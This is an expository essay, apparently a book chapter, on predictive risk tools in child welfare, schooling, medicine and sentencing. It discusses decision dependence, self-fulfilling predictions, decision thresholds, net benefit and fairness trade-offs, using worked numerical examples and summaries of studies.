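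This does not contradict the audit, which compared Black with non-Black households under the tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the tool with what screeners did before it. Screeners used to investigate Black families more often than White families with the same score. The new default seems to have narrowed that gap partly by adding high-scoring White families to the investigations. People who think of an investigation as protection will welcome this, but those who think of it as an intrusion may see it as a harm that is now distributed more fairly.

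Two of the three authors helped build the tool, which the paper discloses along with their continuing work for the county and their interests in a data analytics company. These ties are a reason to want replication, but the figures for who was investigated do not depend on anyone's opinion of the tool.

The paper's claim that decisions improved is less secure, because it defines errors by whether a child was later removed from home. A false negative is a report that the county closed although a child from the household entered foster care within six months. False negatives fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports for White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. A false positive is an investigated report with no removal within six months, and false positives fell by about 4% for both groups. Investigations that confirmed no allegation, the paper's alternative measure of false positives,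 fell by 18%.

Some of the fall in false negatives comes from how they are defined. Suppose the county will remove 100 high-scoring children from their homes within six months, whatever it does about the first call. If it investigates 60 of the first calls, the other 40 children count as false negatives. If it investigates 80, the number halves to 20, but the county still removes the same 100 children. The earlier investigations may have protected them in the meantime, but the count does not measure that. An investigation that leads to help and keeps the family together counts as a false positive.

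Rittenhouse and colleagues say their definition assumes that officials remove only children who are truly victims. They concede that this is not always so, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often officials get it wrong, so the comparison over time would still hold. That is plausible because investigators do not see the score. However, the definition still misses children who were in danger but whom nobody removed.

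An outside team at Stanford University reached a more cautious conclusion in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023). The team found that under the tool's second version, removals within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points after discretionary investigations and by 1.5 points after mandatory ones. Racial differences generally narrowed in the short-term outcomes but widened in some of the longer-term ones. The team could not separate the tool's effects from those of the accompanying policies or the COVID-19 pandemic. A fall in removals is also hard to interpret because the agency itself decides whether to remove a child, so the fall could mean that children were safer or that officials were more reluctant to remove them.

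The best evidence that such scores can protect children comes from Colorado. *Better Together?* (2025), by Grimon and Mills, reports a field experiment with a related tool from the same developers, which also predicts removal within two years. Teams of workers listened to the full account of the call, consulted the score if they had access to it, and discussed the case until they agreed. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, randomly giving workers access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. That result does not depend on removals. It may not transfer to Allegheny County, where the tool comes with a default to investigate and where Black children made up over half of referrals, compared with only 4% of the children involved with the Colorado agency.

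### What screeners and families said

Screeners have used the score selectively. In the first year, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) found that screeners' decisions followed the correct scores, which the screeners had not seen, more closely than the wrong scores they were shown. The screeners had evidently noticed from the rest of the file that something was wrong. Supervisors also overruled about a quarter of the mandatory investigations in the early period.

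But when Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners in 2022, they found that many did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes how screeners made a collaborative "game" of working this out, and some reran the tool with slightly different details to see what changed. Some felt pressure to follow the score and thought managers discounted their feedback. The county had told them in 2017 that the score should never override their judgement, but they had to justify every disagreement in writing, which makes agreeing easier.

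Some screeners disregarded a high score if they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty. Cheng and colleagues calculated that screeners' decisions produced a smaller racial gap than always following the tool would have. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant screeners to follow the tool every time. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that the results depend on the screeners as well as the model.

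Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found similar habits in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on a family's history and lacked context. They rarely changed their decisions to match a score they disagreed with, but they were not opposed to such tools on principle.

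Families and their advocates were more hostile to prediction. Stapleton and colleagues, in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants said that prediction extended surveillance by an agency that punishes families more than it supports them, and that prediction perpetuated existing racism. They wanted affected families to have a say in whether and how agencies use such tools, and some thought the money would do more good if the county gave it to families.

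In its 2024 summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that these concerns "did not appear justified" and pointed out that nobody had shown the participants the evidence of narrowing racial gaps. That is a fair reply to the prediction that the tool would widen those gaps, but it does not address the parents who would rather have the money or those who regard the investigation itself as something to prevent. In the county's model, a removal counts as a sign that a child was in danger, while some of these parents see the removal itself as the bad outcome.

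## Predicting an outcome that the system is meant to change

When a council gives a pupil a mentor because a model expects the pupil to leave school, it hopes to make the forecast wrong. The council's old records also include pupils who stayed only because somebody helped them, and the analyst has to decide how to handle their records. Weather forecasters don't have this problem. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make rain less likely, so they can learn from old weather records without asking who had one.

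The umbrella comes from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, who contrast it with a rain dance. A policymaker who is thinking of paying for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while someone leaving for work only needs to know how likely rain is. If a is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the value of doing slightly more of a is

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

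The first term is what the action is worth for a given outcome, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The second is the value of any change in the outcome that the action causes. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which has no effect on rain, and the first is zero for a rain dance, which has no value apart from its effect on rain.

Their main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who soon dies of something else. They predicted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery, leaving out the first month because the surgery itself might have caused those deaths. The decision to operate therefore had little effect on the outcome they predicted, just as carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain.

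Kleinberg and colleagues also list the targeting of programmes at high-risk young people as an umbrella problem. This classification is harder to accept, because a mentor is meant to change whether the pupil leaves, so the second term matters most. The classification could still hold if Y were defined as what would happen without a mentor, since a mentor can't change that. But the records don't contain that outcome for any pupil who had a mentor.

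### Recorded risk and risk without help

Let X be what the town knows about a pupil before anyone decides whether to help. Let T be 1 if the pupil gets a mentor and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the pupil leaves early and 0 if not. The expected recorded outcome, E[Y|X], is the average of Y among pupils with the same X, whether or not they had a mentor. Y(0) is the outcome a pupil would have had without a mentor, and E[Y(0)|X] is its average among the same pupils. Decision dependence can make the two averages very different.

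Suppose a past year group had 1,000 pupils, and 100 of them had missed more than a fifth of their lessons at age 12. The school gave mentors to 80 of these 100 and to nobody else. Half of the high-absence pupils leave school early if they have no mentor, but only one in twenty do if they have one.

| Group | Pupils | With a mentor | Recorded leavers | Leavers if nobody had a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
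| High absence | 100 | 80 | 14 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 0 | 135 | 135 |

The recorded leaving rates are 14% for high-absence pupils and 15% for the rest, so a model trained on all the records will rate the high-absence pupils as slightly safer. If the council relied on these ratings and moved 100 mentoring places from high-absence pupils to others, 36 more of those high-absence pupils would leave. The move would prevent only about 15 departures among the other pupils, even if every mentor succeeded.

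The gap can be sizeable in real records too. In one dataset from Allegheny County, about 25% of children were referred to the hotline again. Zhang and Coston estimate that the figure would have been about 30% if the county had closed every case without an investigation and 20% if it had investigated every one.

The analyst in the town could train the model only on pupils without mentors. Ten of the 20 high-absence pupils in that group left, which gives the right answer of 50%. This works under four assumptions:

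- **Consistency.** For a pupil who had no mentor, the recorded outcome is Y(0).
- **No interference.** One pupil's mentor does not affect whether another pupil leaves.
- **Conditional ignorability.** Among pupils with the same X, having a mentor is unrelated to what would have happened without one.
- **Overlap.** For every X that needs a prediction, some pupils had no mentor.

Then

E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y(0)|X, T=0] = E[Y|X, T=0]

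where the first step uses ignorability and the second uses consistency. The analyst can also weight each pupil without a mentor by one divided by the probability of having no mentor. For the high-absence group that is 1/0.2, or 5, so the ten leavers count as 50 out of 100 and the answer is the same.

Ignorability is usually the hardest assumption to defend. Perhaps teachers gave mentors to the pupils who seemed most miserable, and nobody recorded misery. The 20 pupils without mentors would then have been less likely to leave than the other 80 would have been without help. If 60% of those 80 would have left without mentors, the group's true risk without mentors is 58%. The error can't be detected from the data because nobody observed what those 80 pupils would have done without a mentor.

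A New Zealand model built from the records of over 400,000 people predicts that a certain woman's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. This is no reason for her to stop taking it. According to *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024), the difference is probably because people with past episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, were more likely to be on the drugs. A model trained only on people who weren't taking the drugs would also predict a risk of about 8%. By contrast, a review of models for patients on heart-lung machines found that all 58 studies had used only patients who received the treatment, although 11 of them aimed mainly to help doctors decide whether to start it.

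### The asthma patients who seemed safe

The best-known example of decision dependence comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that one method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

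A neural network was the most accurate model, scoring 0.86 for ranking accuracy on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, it might have treated pregnancy as protective if pregnant women also received extra care. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It again rated asthma as protective. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspect extra care was the cause there too.

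They suggest that experts delete such a term or redraw it by hand. This is better than sending asthma patients home, but the expert has to guess how large the correction should be. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. If they would do so under any hospital policy, that part of their lower risk is real, and an expert who reversed the whole pattern would overcorrect.

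Caruana (2022) notes that the original model suits health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. E[Y|X] is the right target for them, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the risk that patient would face there.

### Risk without what?

Even E[Y(0)|X] is incomplete until somebody specifies what condition the zero stands for, because a pupil with no mentor still has teachers, a doctor and perhaps a helpful grandmother. Choosing that condition, like choosing the baseline for a harm, requires a judgement about what matters.

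The choice can greatly change the figures. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) uses data on 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients to answer four questions about a 50-year-old starting treatment.

| Event within ten years | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Death, if nobody received a kidney transplant | 59–62% |
| Death, with transplants as available as in recent years | 43% |
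| Death before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |

A patient planning the next ten years may want the second figure, and somebody campaigning for more organ donors may prefer the third. A doctor deciding who should get a transplant needs the first, which estimates what happens without one. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it depends on assumptions like ignorability that nobody can test with the data. The other three assume that hospitals will keep allocating transplants as before, which becomes false if a hospital changes its allocation because of the predictions.

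Mixing up these targets can lead doctors to treat too few people. British doctors use a score called QRISK3, which estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, to help decide who should start statins. Its developers used data from people who were not on statins at first but ignored whether they started later. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a doctor who reads the score as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk. In *Invited Commentary*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) observe that offering treatment to people with high scores implicitly assumes that the score is their risk without treatment.

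Suppose the town has one place left and three candidates, with these chances of leaving early:

| | No help | Usual help | Best available help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pupil B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pupil C | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each pupil has the highest risk in one column. Ranking by the first column favours the pupil who would be in most danger if the town did nothing, and ranking by the second favours the one whom existing services are failing. Ranking by the third favours C, whom the town does not yet know how to help. Knowing this may be useful for planning research, but it is a poor reason to give C the place.

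If the place would replace usual help with the best available help, B would gain most, because B's risk would fall by 0.30, A's by 0.15 and C's not at all. But if A would otherwise get no help, A's risk would fall by 0.55. More data would improve the estimates in every column, but the council would still have to decide which comparison to use and whether to favour need or benefit.

### What AI systems do when nobody specifies the target

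Zhang and Coston's study of AI-written prediction code tested whether the code models write estimates E[Y(0)|X] rather than E[Y|X]. Depending on the task, the right target was new referrals if the agency closed a case, health costs if a patient did not join a care programme, or earnings if a jobseeker did not get training. They wrote seven versions of the prompt and collected 9,240 responses. The table covers five of the versions and gives the percentage of responses whose code used an acceptable method, first for the six older models and then for the five newer ones.

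| Guidance in the prompt | Child welfare | Employment | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 23 | 20 / 78 | 0 / 2 |
| Plain description of the decision and its effects | 51 / 100 | 51 / 99 | 57 / 99 |
| Formal target and assumption | 93 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 96 / 100 |
| Instruction to train on untreated cases | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Target, assumption and procedure | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

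To do well, the newer models needed only a few sentences of ordinary English about how the agency would use the predictions. Without this description, they did well only in employment. Zhang and Coston suspect this is because the employment data are well known among researchers who study cause and effect, so they may have been in the models' training data.

Read literally, the child-welfare prompt without guidance called for a model of whether a child was "re-referred", so code that predicts the recorded outcome met the request. But the prompt also stated that the predictions would inform screening decisions, which strongly suggests that the literal request was the wrong one. In 57% of the newer models' responses to that prompt, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not solve it. Most of those responses also included a warning that the code did not estimate risk without intervention,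 but an analyst who only ran the code would not see it.

The predictions could still be wrong even with a score of 100%. Zhang and Coston did not run the code, and they counted training on untreated cases as correct because they assumed ignorability, which fails for the New Zealand blood pressure drugs. When the prompt told models to train on untreated cases, only 21% of the newer models' acceptable responses and 2% of the older models' mentioned any assumption behind the method. An analyst could easily follow that instruction without asking why some people were not treated.

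### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A prediction is *self-defeating* if people's response to it makes it less likely to come true, and *self-fulfilling* if their response makes it more likely to. Preventive systems aim to make self-defeating predictions, so it is awkward to judge these systems by their accuracy.

Suppose a model flags 100 pupils, 50 of whom would leave school without help, and mentors persuade 40 of those 50 to stay. The records will show that only ten of the flagged pupils left. Comparing the predictions with the records will therefore give 90 false positives, although there were only 50, and the model will look less accurate the more pupils the mentors persuade. The records also won't show which 40 pupils stayed because of the mentors, since the 50 who would have stayed anyway are recorded in the same way.

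Retraining on these records can undo the success. In the earlier example, mentors reduced the recorded risk for high-absence pupils to 14%. A council that updated its model every year might therefore withdraw the mentors, see half of the high-absence pupils leave, and bring the mentors back a few years later.

Self-fulfilling predictions cause the opposite trouble, because a harmful system can appear accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. If 60% of the slow group survive six months with or without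 it, while 40% of the fast group survive with it and 20% without, the new policy leaves survival in the slow group at 60% and lowers it in the fast group from 40% to 20%. The model then separates the two groups better than before because more patients in the fast group die.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a change in ranking accuracy can't settle whether a model helped. They consider a simple setting in which doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and the model now divides patients into two groups. If doctors once treated no one and now treat the high-risk group, a fall in accuracy means that the treatment helped. If they once treated everyone and now treat only the high-risk group, a fall means that the low-risk patients are worse off without it. A hospital that automatically withdrew a model when its accuracy fell might withdraw one that was saving lives.

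They reach a similar result for *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people to whom it gives a probability of 0.3 go on to have the outcome. If it stays well calibrated after doctors start using it, the outcome must be as common as before among people given the same probability, so they conclude that such a model is useless for decisions. That goes slightly too far, because a hospital might use the model to stop giving people an unpleasant drug that never worked, which would be worth doing even though survival wouldn't change.

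The more reliable test is to compare people's outcomes with and without the system. Van Geloven and colleagues (2024) recommend randomised trials that compare hospitals using a model with hospitals following their standard procedure. The comparison should be with what staff would do without the system, since they would usually still take some action. The alternative might be a judge's own discretion or a manual rule about who gets housing first. Liu and colleagues call it the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term they take from others.

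### Risk scores that may help to cause reoffending

Courts may produce self-fulfilling predictions when they use risk scores in sentencing. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) describes a fictional 18-year-old, Terrell, who has no criminal record but is arrested for possessing drugs with intent to sell. A tool rates him as high risk, so the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. There, a cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man who owes the gang money. The prediction came true, but Terrell might never have killed anyone if the tool had given him a low score.

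The argument depends on two causal links. One is that scores affect sentences. When a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis, the judge cited his risk assessment among the reasons for refusing probation. The court later said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should have asked whether the sentence would have been the same if the scores had been *different*. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores along with other factors.

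The other, weaker link is that prison makes some people more likely to reoffend, for example by cutting them off from their families or making it harder to find work. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies that compare otherwise similar defendants who did and did not go to prison. These comparisons also need the ignorability assumption, because judges may imprison people for reasons that researchers can't see. The effect may also depend on the prison. Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues (2020) found that imprisonment in Norway reduced reoffending, mainly among people who had not been working before prison. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen claim to show only that self-fulfilling scores are possible, and they don't identify a real case.

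If a high-risk label makes prison more likely, and prison makes reoffending more likely, a worthless tool could pass ordinary testing. Suppose 200 defendants each have a 30% chance of reoffending on probation and a 45% chance after prison. A tool labels half of them "high risk" at random, and judges imprison that half and put the rest on probation. About 45 of the high-risk defendants and 30 of the others will reoffend, so the tool will seem to work in a follow-up study.

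Decisions that people made before a tool existed can also cause the problem. In another example, courts have been especially likely to imprison people with blue hair. If prison causes reoffending, blue hair will predict it. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen suggest comparing people who received the same sentence, among whom blue hair should no longer make a difference. They admit this check is crude, and it can mislead. If judges also imprison people for a violent temper that nobody records, prisoners with blue hair will on average have milder tempers than other prisoners, and blue hair will look like a sign of lower risk.

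They mainly propose that developers predict each defendant's risk separately for each possible sentence. They answer two objections. The first is that risk scores can also do good by changing outcomes, as when a low score keeps someone out of a prison that would have made him worse. They reply that they want courts to know about such effects, not necessarily to remove them. The second is that the standard is too demanding, so nobody will build the tools and courts will lose their benefits. They reply that they are not asking for a moratorium, because a judge's private hunch can also be self-fulfilling and is harder to examine.

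That second reply is fair, but courts still use single scores in the meantime. Separate predictions would also require good evidence about how each sentence affects people like the defendant. Where it exists, that evidence could change a judge's decision. A single score of "high risk" looks like a reason for prison, but a predicted risk of 30% on probation and 45% after prison is a reason to choose probation, at least for a judge whose main aim is to prevent the next crime.

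## How much each outcome and each mistake should count

A judge who knows that a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending on probation still has to decide whether 30% is too high. Similarly, even if the council knew exactly how likely a pupil was to leave without a mentor's help, whether it should offer a mentor would also depend on how much mentors help pupils who would have left and how much trouble they cause for pupils who would have stayed.

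### The threshold as a ratio

Let p be the probability that a pupil will leave early without help. Let B be the benefit of giving a place to a pupil who would have left, and C the cost of giving one to a pupil who would have stayed. On average, offering this pupil a place brings a gain of pB and a loss of (1 − p)C. The gain is at least as large as the loss if

pB ≥ (1 − p)C, or p ≥ C/(B + C)

The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of B to C. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine in the 1970s. In their version, B is the difference that treatment makes to the utility of a patient who has the disease, and C is the utility that a healthy patient loses by being treated. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out and revises this version.

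Suppose the town's model is well calibrated and gives a probability of leaving of 0.80 to 20 pupils, 0.55 to another 20, 0.30 to 60, 0.16 to 200, 0.09 to 300 and 0.04 to the other 400. As before, 120 of the 1,000 would leave if they got no help.

| B : C | Threshold | Pupils flagged | Would have left | Flagged for nothing | Leavers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 0.75 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 104 |
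| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 40 | 27 | 13 | 93 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.25 | 100 | 45 | 55 | 75 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.10 | 300 | 77 | 223 | 43 |
| 19 : 1 | 0.05 | 600 | 104 | 496 | 16 |

A needless hour with a mentor does a pupil little harm, so a ratio of 9 to 1 or even 19 to 1 may be reasonable. If the council thinks a needless police visit does three times as much harm as a useful one does good, it should send officers to only 20 homes.

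The council's original threshold was 0.25 because it had 100 places, and nobody discussed B or C. If its members believe that reaching one leaver is worth nine needless places, they should want 300 places, since the next 200 would reach another 32 leavers. The council could easily miss this argument for a larger budget if everyone thought of the top 100 as "the pupils at risk".

B is an average over all the pupils who would have left, including those who leave despite having a mentor. It also subtracts the burden of the time these pupils give up. Suppose mentoring prevents 40% of departures, and the time it takes is a tenth as bad for a pupil as leaving early. If leaving early counts as 1, B is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and C is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.25. Dividing the burden by the share of departures prevented (0.1/0.4) gives the same answer. If mentoring prevented only 5% of departures, the threshold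 would be 2. No probability can exceed 1, so the council should give nobody a mentor.

Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend this second form when the "disease" is the event the treatment is meant to prevent, as in most preventive prediction. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and may have another. Blood thinners prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. A doctor who includes the risk of another clot in both the probability and the benefit counts it twice, which makes the threshold too high.

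They also multiply the harm by a number for how bad the patient thinks a bleed is compared with a clot. If a drug prevents 80% of clots and causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients, the threshold is 2.5% for a patient who thinks the two are equally bad and 5% for one who thinks a bleed is twice as bad. Two patients with the same 4% risk could therefore both be right to make opposite choices. Many guidelines call a five-year risk of another clot "high" above 30% and "low" at 3% or less, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how anyone had calculated these cut-offs.

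### Comparing models by net benefit

The same relation gives a way to compare models, called *decision curve analysis*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. If a council's threshold is t, it is acting as if C/B equals t/(1 − t), so each false positive cancels out that fraction of a true positive. For n people,

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t)

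Analysts calculate net benefit for a range of thresholds, plot the results as a curve, and compare each model with intervening for everybody and for nobody. Suppose the head teacher can name 50 pupils without using a model, and 35 of them would leave. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 pupils, measured in leavers reached. Giving nobody a place always scores 0.

| Threshold | Model | Head teacher's list | A place for everyone |
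|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 78 | 34 | 74 |
| 0.10 | 52 | 33 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 27 | 30 | −173 |
| 0.50 | 14 | 20 | −760 |

The model is better for a council that worries mainly about missing leavers, and the head teacher's list is better for one that worries more about bothering pupils needlessly. At a threshold of 0.05, the model is barely better than offering everyone a mentor, so the council might decide the small gain doesn't justify searching 1,000 pupils' records.

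Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading the threshold as a "preference". They imagine a study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer, one in ten of whom has aggressive cancer. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For that doctor, using their example model would be equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers. A patient with young children might be so worried about cancer that his threshold was below 2 or 3%. He would do better to have the biopsy whatever the model predicted.

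Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how much a model's mistakes matter. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave a model's ranking accuracy unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed.

Decision curves show how much the value judgement matters, but somebody must still decide which thresholds are reasonable. Vickers and colleagues end their curve at 20% because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026), the main range of thresholds runs from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral for expert review or further tests, and at 30% it counts about 2.3 times as much. If one model is best across the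 whole range, doctors who disagree about this ratio can still choose the same model.

### Whether analysts can leave the judgement to others

Philosophers have long argued about whether scientists have to make such judgements. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they do. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

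This is the argument from *inductive risk*. It concerns how much evidence a claim needs, whereas the value judgement in a mixed claim is part of a definition. The argument would apply even to a value-free outcome such as rain.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey. Both can use the same probability, but no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can suit both, and applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for anyone with less at stake.

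Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view faced great difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and that it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

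Jeffrey's advice to supply probabilities is often good in preventive prediction. Suppose the analyst gives the council only a list of pupils flagged at the threshold of 0.05, which suits mentoring. The police then ask for the list so they can visit pupils who may leave school. At the ratio of 1 to 3, they should visit 20 homes, but the list has 600 names and doesn't show which 20. If the analyst had supplied probabilities, the police could have applied their own threshold.

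But when a system produces only a flag, someone has already made the decision that Jeffrey wanted to leave to others. A hospital's sepsis alarm has to ring at some level of risk, and whoever sets that level decides how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case. Allegheny County made a similar decision when it set the score for its "High-Risk Protocol". Developers can let users adjust the level, which would satisfy Jeffrey, but many users will keep the default.

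His reply is weaker against choices analysts make before they have a probability to report. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), discusses studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Before anyone could calculate a cancer rate, pathologists had to judge whether each borderline growth on a slide was a tumour, and experts who examined the same slides disagreed. Calling the doubtful growths tumours makes the study less likely to miss a danger but more likely to raise a false alarm.

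Labels create the same problem for the town. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 past pupils are known to have left early and another 40 disappeared from the register. The average risk is 14% if the analyst counts the 40 as leavers, 10% if the analyst counts them as having stayed, and 10.4% if the analyst drops them. An analyst who thinks missing a leaver is the worse mistake has a reason to count the 40 as leavers. That choice will raise some pupils' scores more than others', so the council, which sees only the finished probabilities, can't undo it by moving the threshold.

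A defender of Jeffrey could say that the analyst should report all three versions, or estimate how likely each missing pupil is to have left. This is a good answer for one such choice, but ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions, and somebody would have to decide which ones to show the council. The analyst must also decide when the model is accurate enough to release. That decision is much like accepting a hypothesis, and it should depend on what will happen to pupils if the model is wrong.

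Analysts can avoid building a ratio of harms into a model's training, where it isn't needed. Standard training methods are designed to produce accurate probabilities, regardless of how harmful each kind of error is. Some teams instead count each missed case as, say, ten errors during training, which usually inflates the predicted probabilities. If a council then also set a low threshold for acting on them, it would count the harm of missed cases twice.

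Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about which of these judgements they were making, since otherwise they would make them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". He didn't think scientists should hide the judgements or be ashamed of them.

### Trade-offs in recidivism scores

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies this argument to tools that predict reoffending. He draws on inductive risk and the broader idea of *epistemic risk*, the risk of going wrong at any stage of an inquiry. People who build a machine-learning system must trade some aims against others, and those trade-offs reflect values. He therefore concludes that such systems contain values in much the same way as human decisions do, and that some of these choices affect certain groups more than others. For example, a developer who counts any arrest within two years as reoffending will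 label more people as reoffenders than one who counts only convictions.

This matters for the argument that a score makes sentencing more objective. Biddle examines the Loomis case from Wisconsin, in which the company that made the risk tool COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. Neither Loomis nor the judge could examine how the developers had made these trade-offs. A judge who gives too much weight to avoiding crime can at least explain that view in court, and a higher court can review it.

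One trade-off concerns how mistakes fall on different groups. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that if a "high risk" label is right equally often in two groups that reoffend at different rates, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate (FPR, the share of non-reoffenders who get the label) and the same false negative rate (FNR, the share of reoffenders who don't), unless the predictions are perfect. This is because, in any group, FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the share who reoffend and PPV is the share of people labelled "high risk" who do. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result for calibrated scores. In COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending, and a "high risk" label was right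 about six times in ten for both groups. But 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received that label, compared with 23% of White defendants who did not, while the tool missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of White ones. A court can insist that the label be right equally often for both groups, or that people who won't reoffend face the same risk of a wrong label whatever their race. The second would generally require different thresholds for the two groups, and so weigh the same mistake differently depending on the defendant's race. Statistics can't settle which is fairer, and getting rid of the algorithm wouldn't avoid the choice, because human predictions involve the same trade-offs, as Skeem and Lowenkamp point out in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*.

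### Adding up outcomes of unequal gravity

The town might want a single score that covers early leaving, arrests and hospital admissions for self-harm. The weights it chooses can change which pupil comes first, as with these two:

| | Leaving early | Arrest | Self-harm admission | Sum | Sum with self-harm counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil D | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
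| Pupil E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

D ranks higher than E if all three outcomes count equally, but E ranks higher if an admission for self-harm counts as five times as bad as either of the other two.

Medical researchers face this problem with *composite outcomes*, which count a patient as having a bad outcome if any of several events occurs. Deaths are often too rare for a trial of affordable size to detect a difference, so researchers add heart attacks, strokes or hospital stays. The more common events then tend to determine the trial's result. According to *Composite end points and competing risks analysis*, a review by Ferreira-González and colleagues found that most composites depend mainly on the outcomes that patients and clinicians consider less important.

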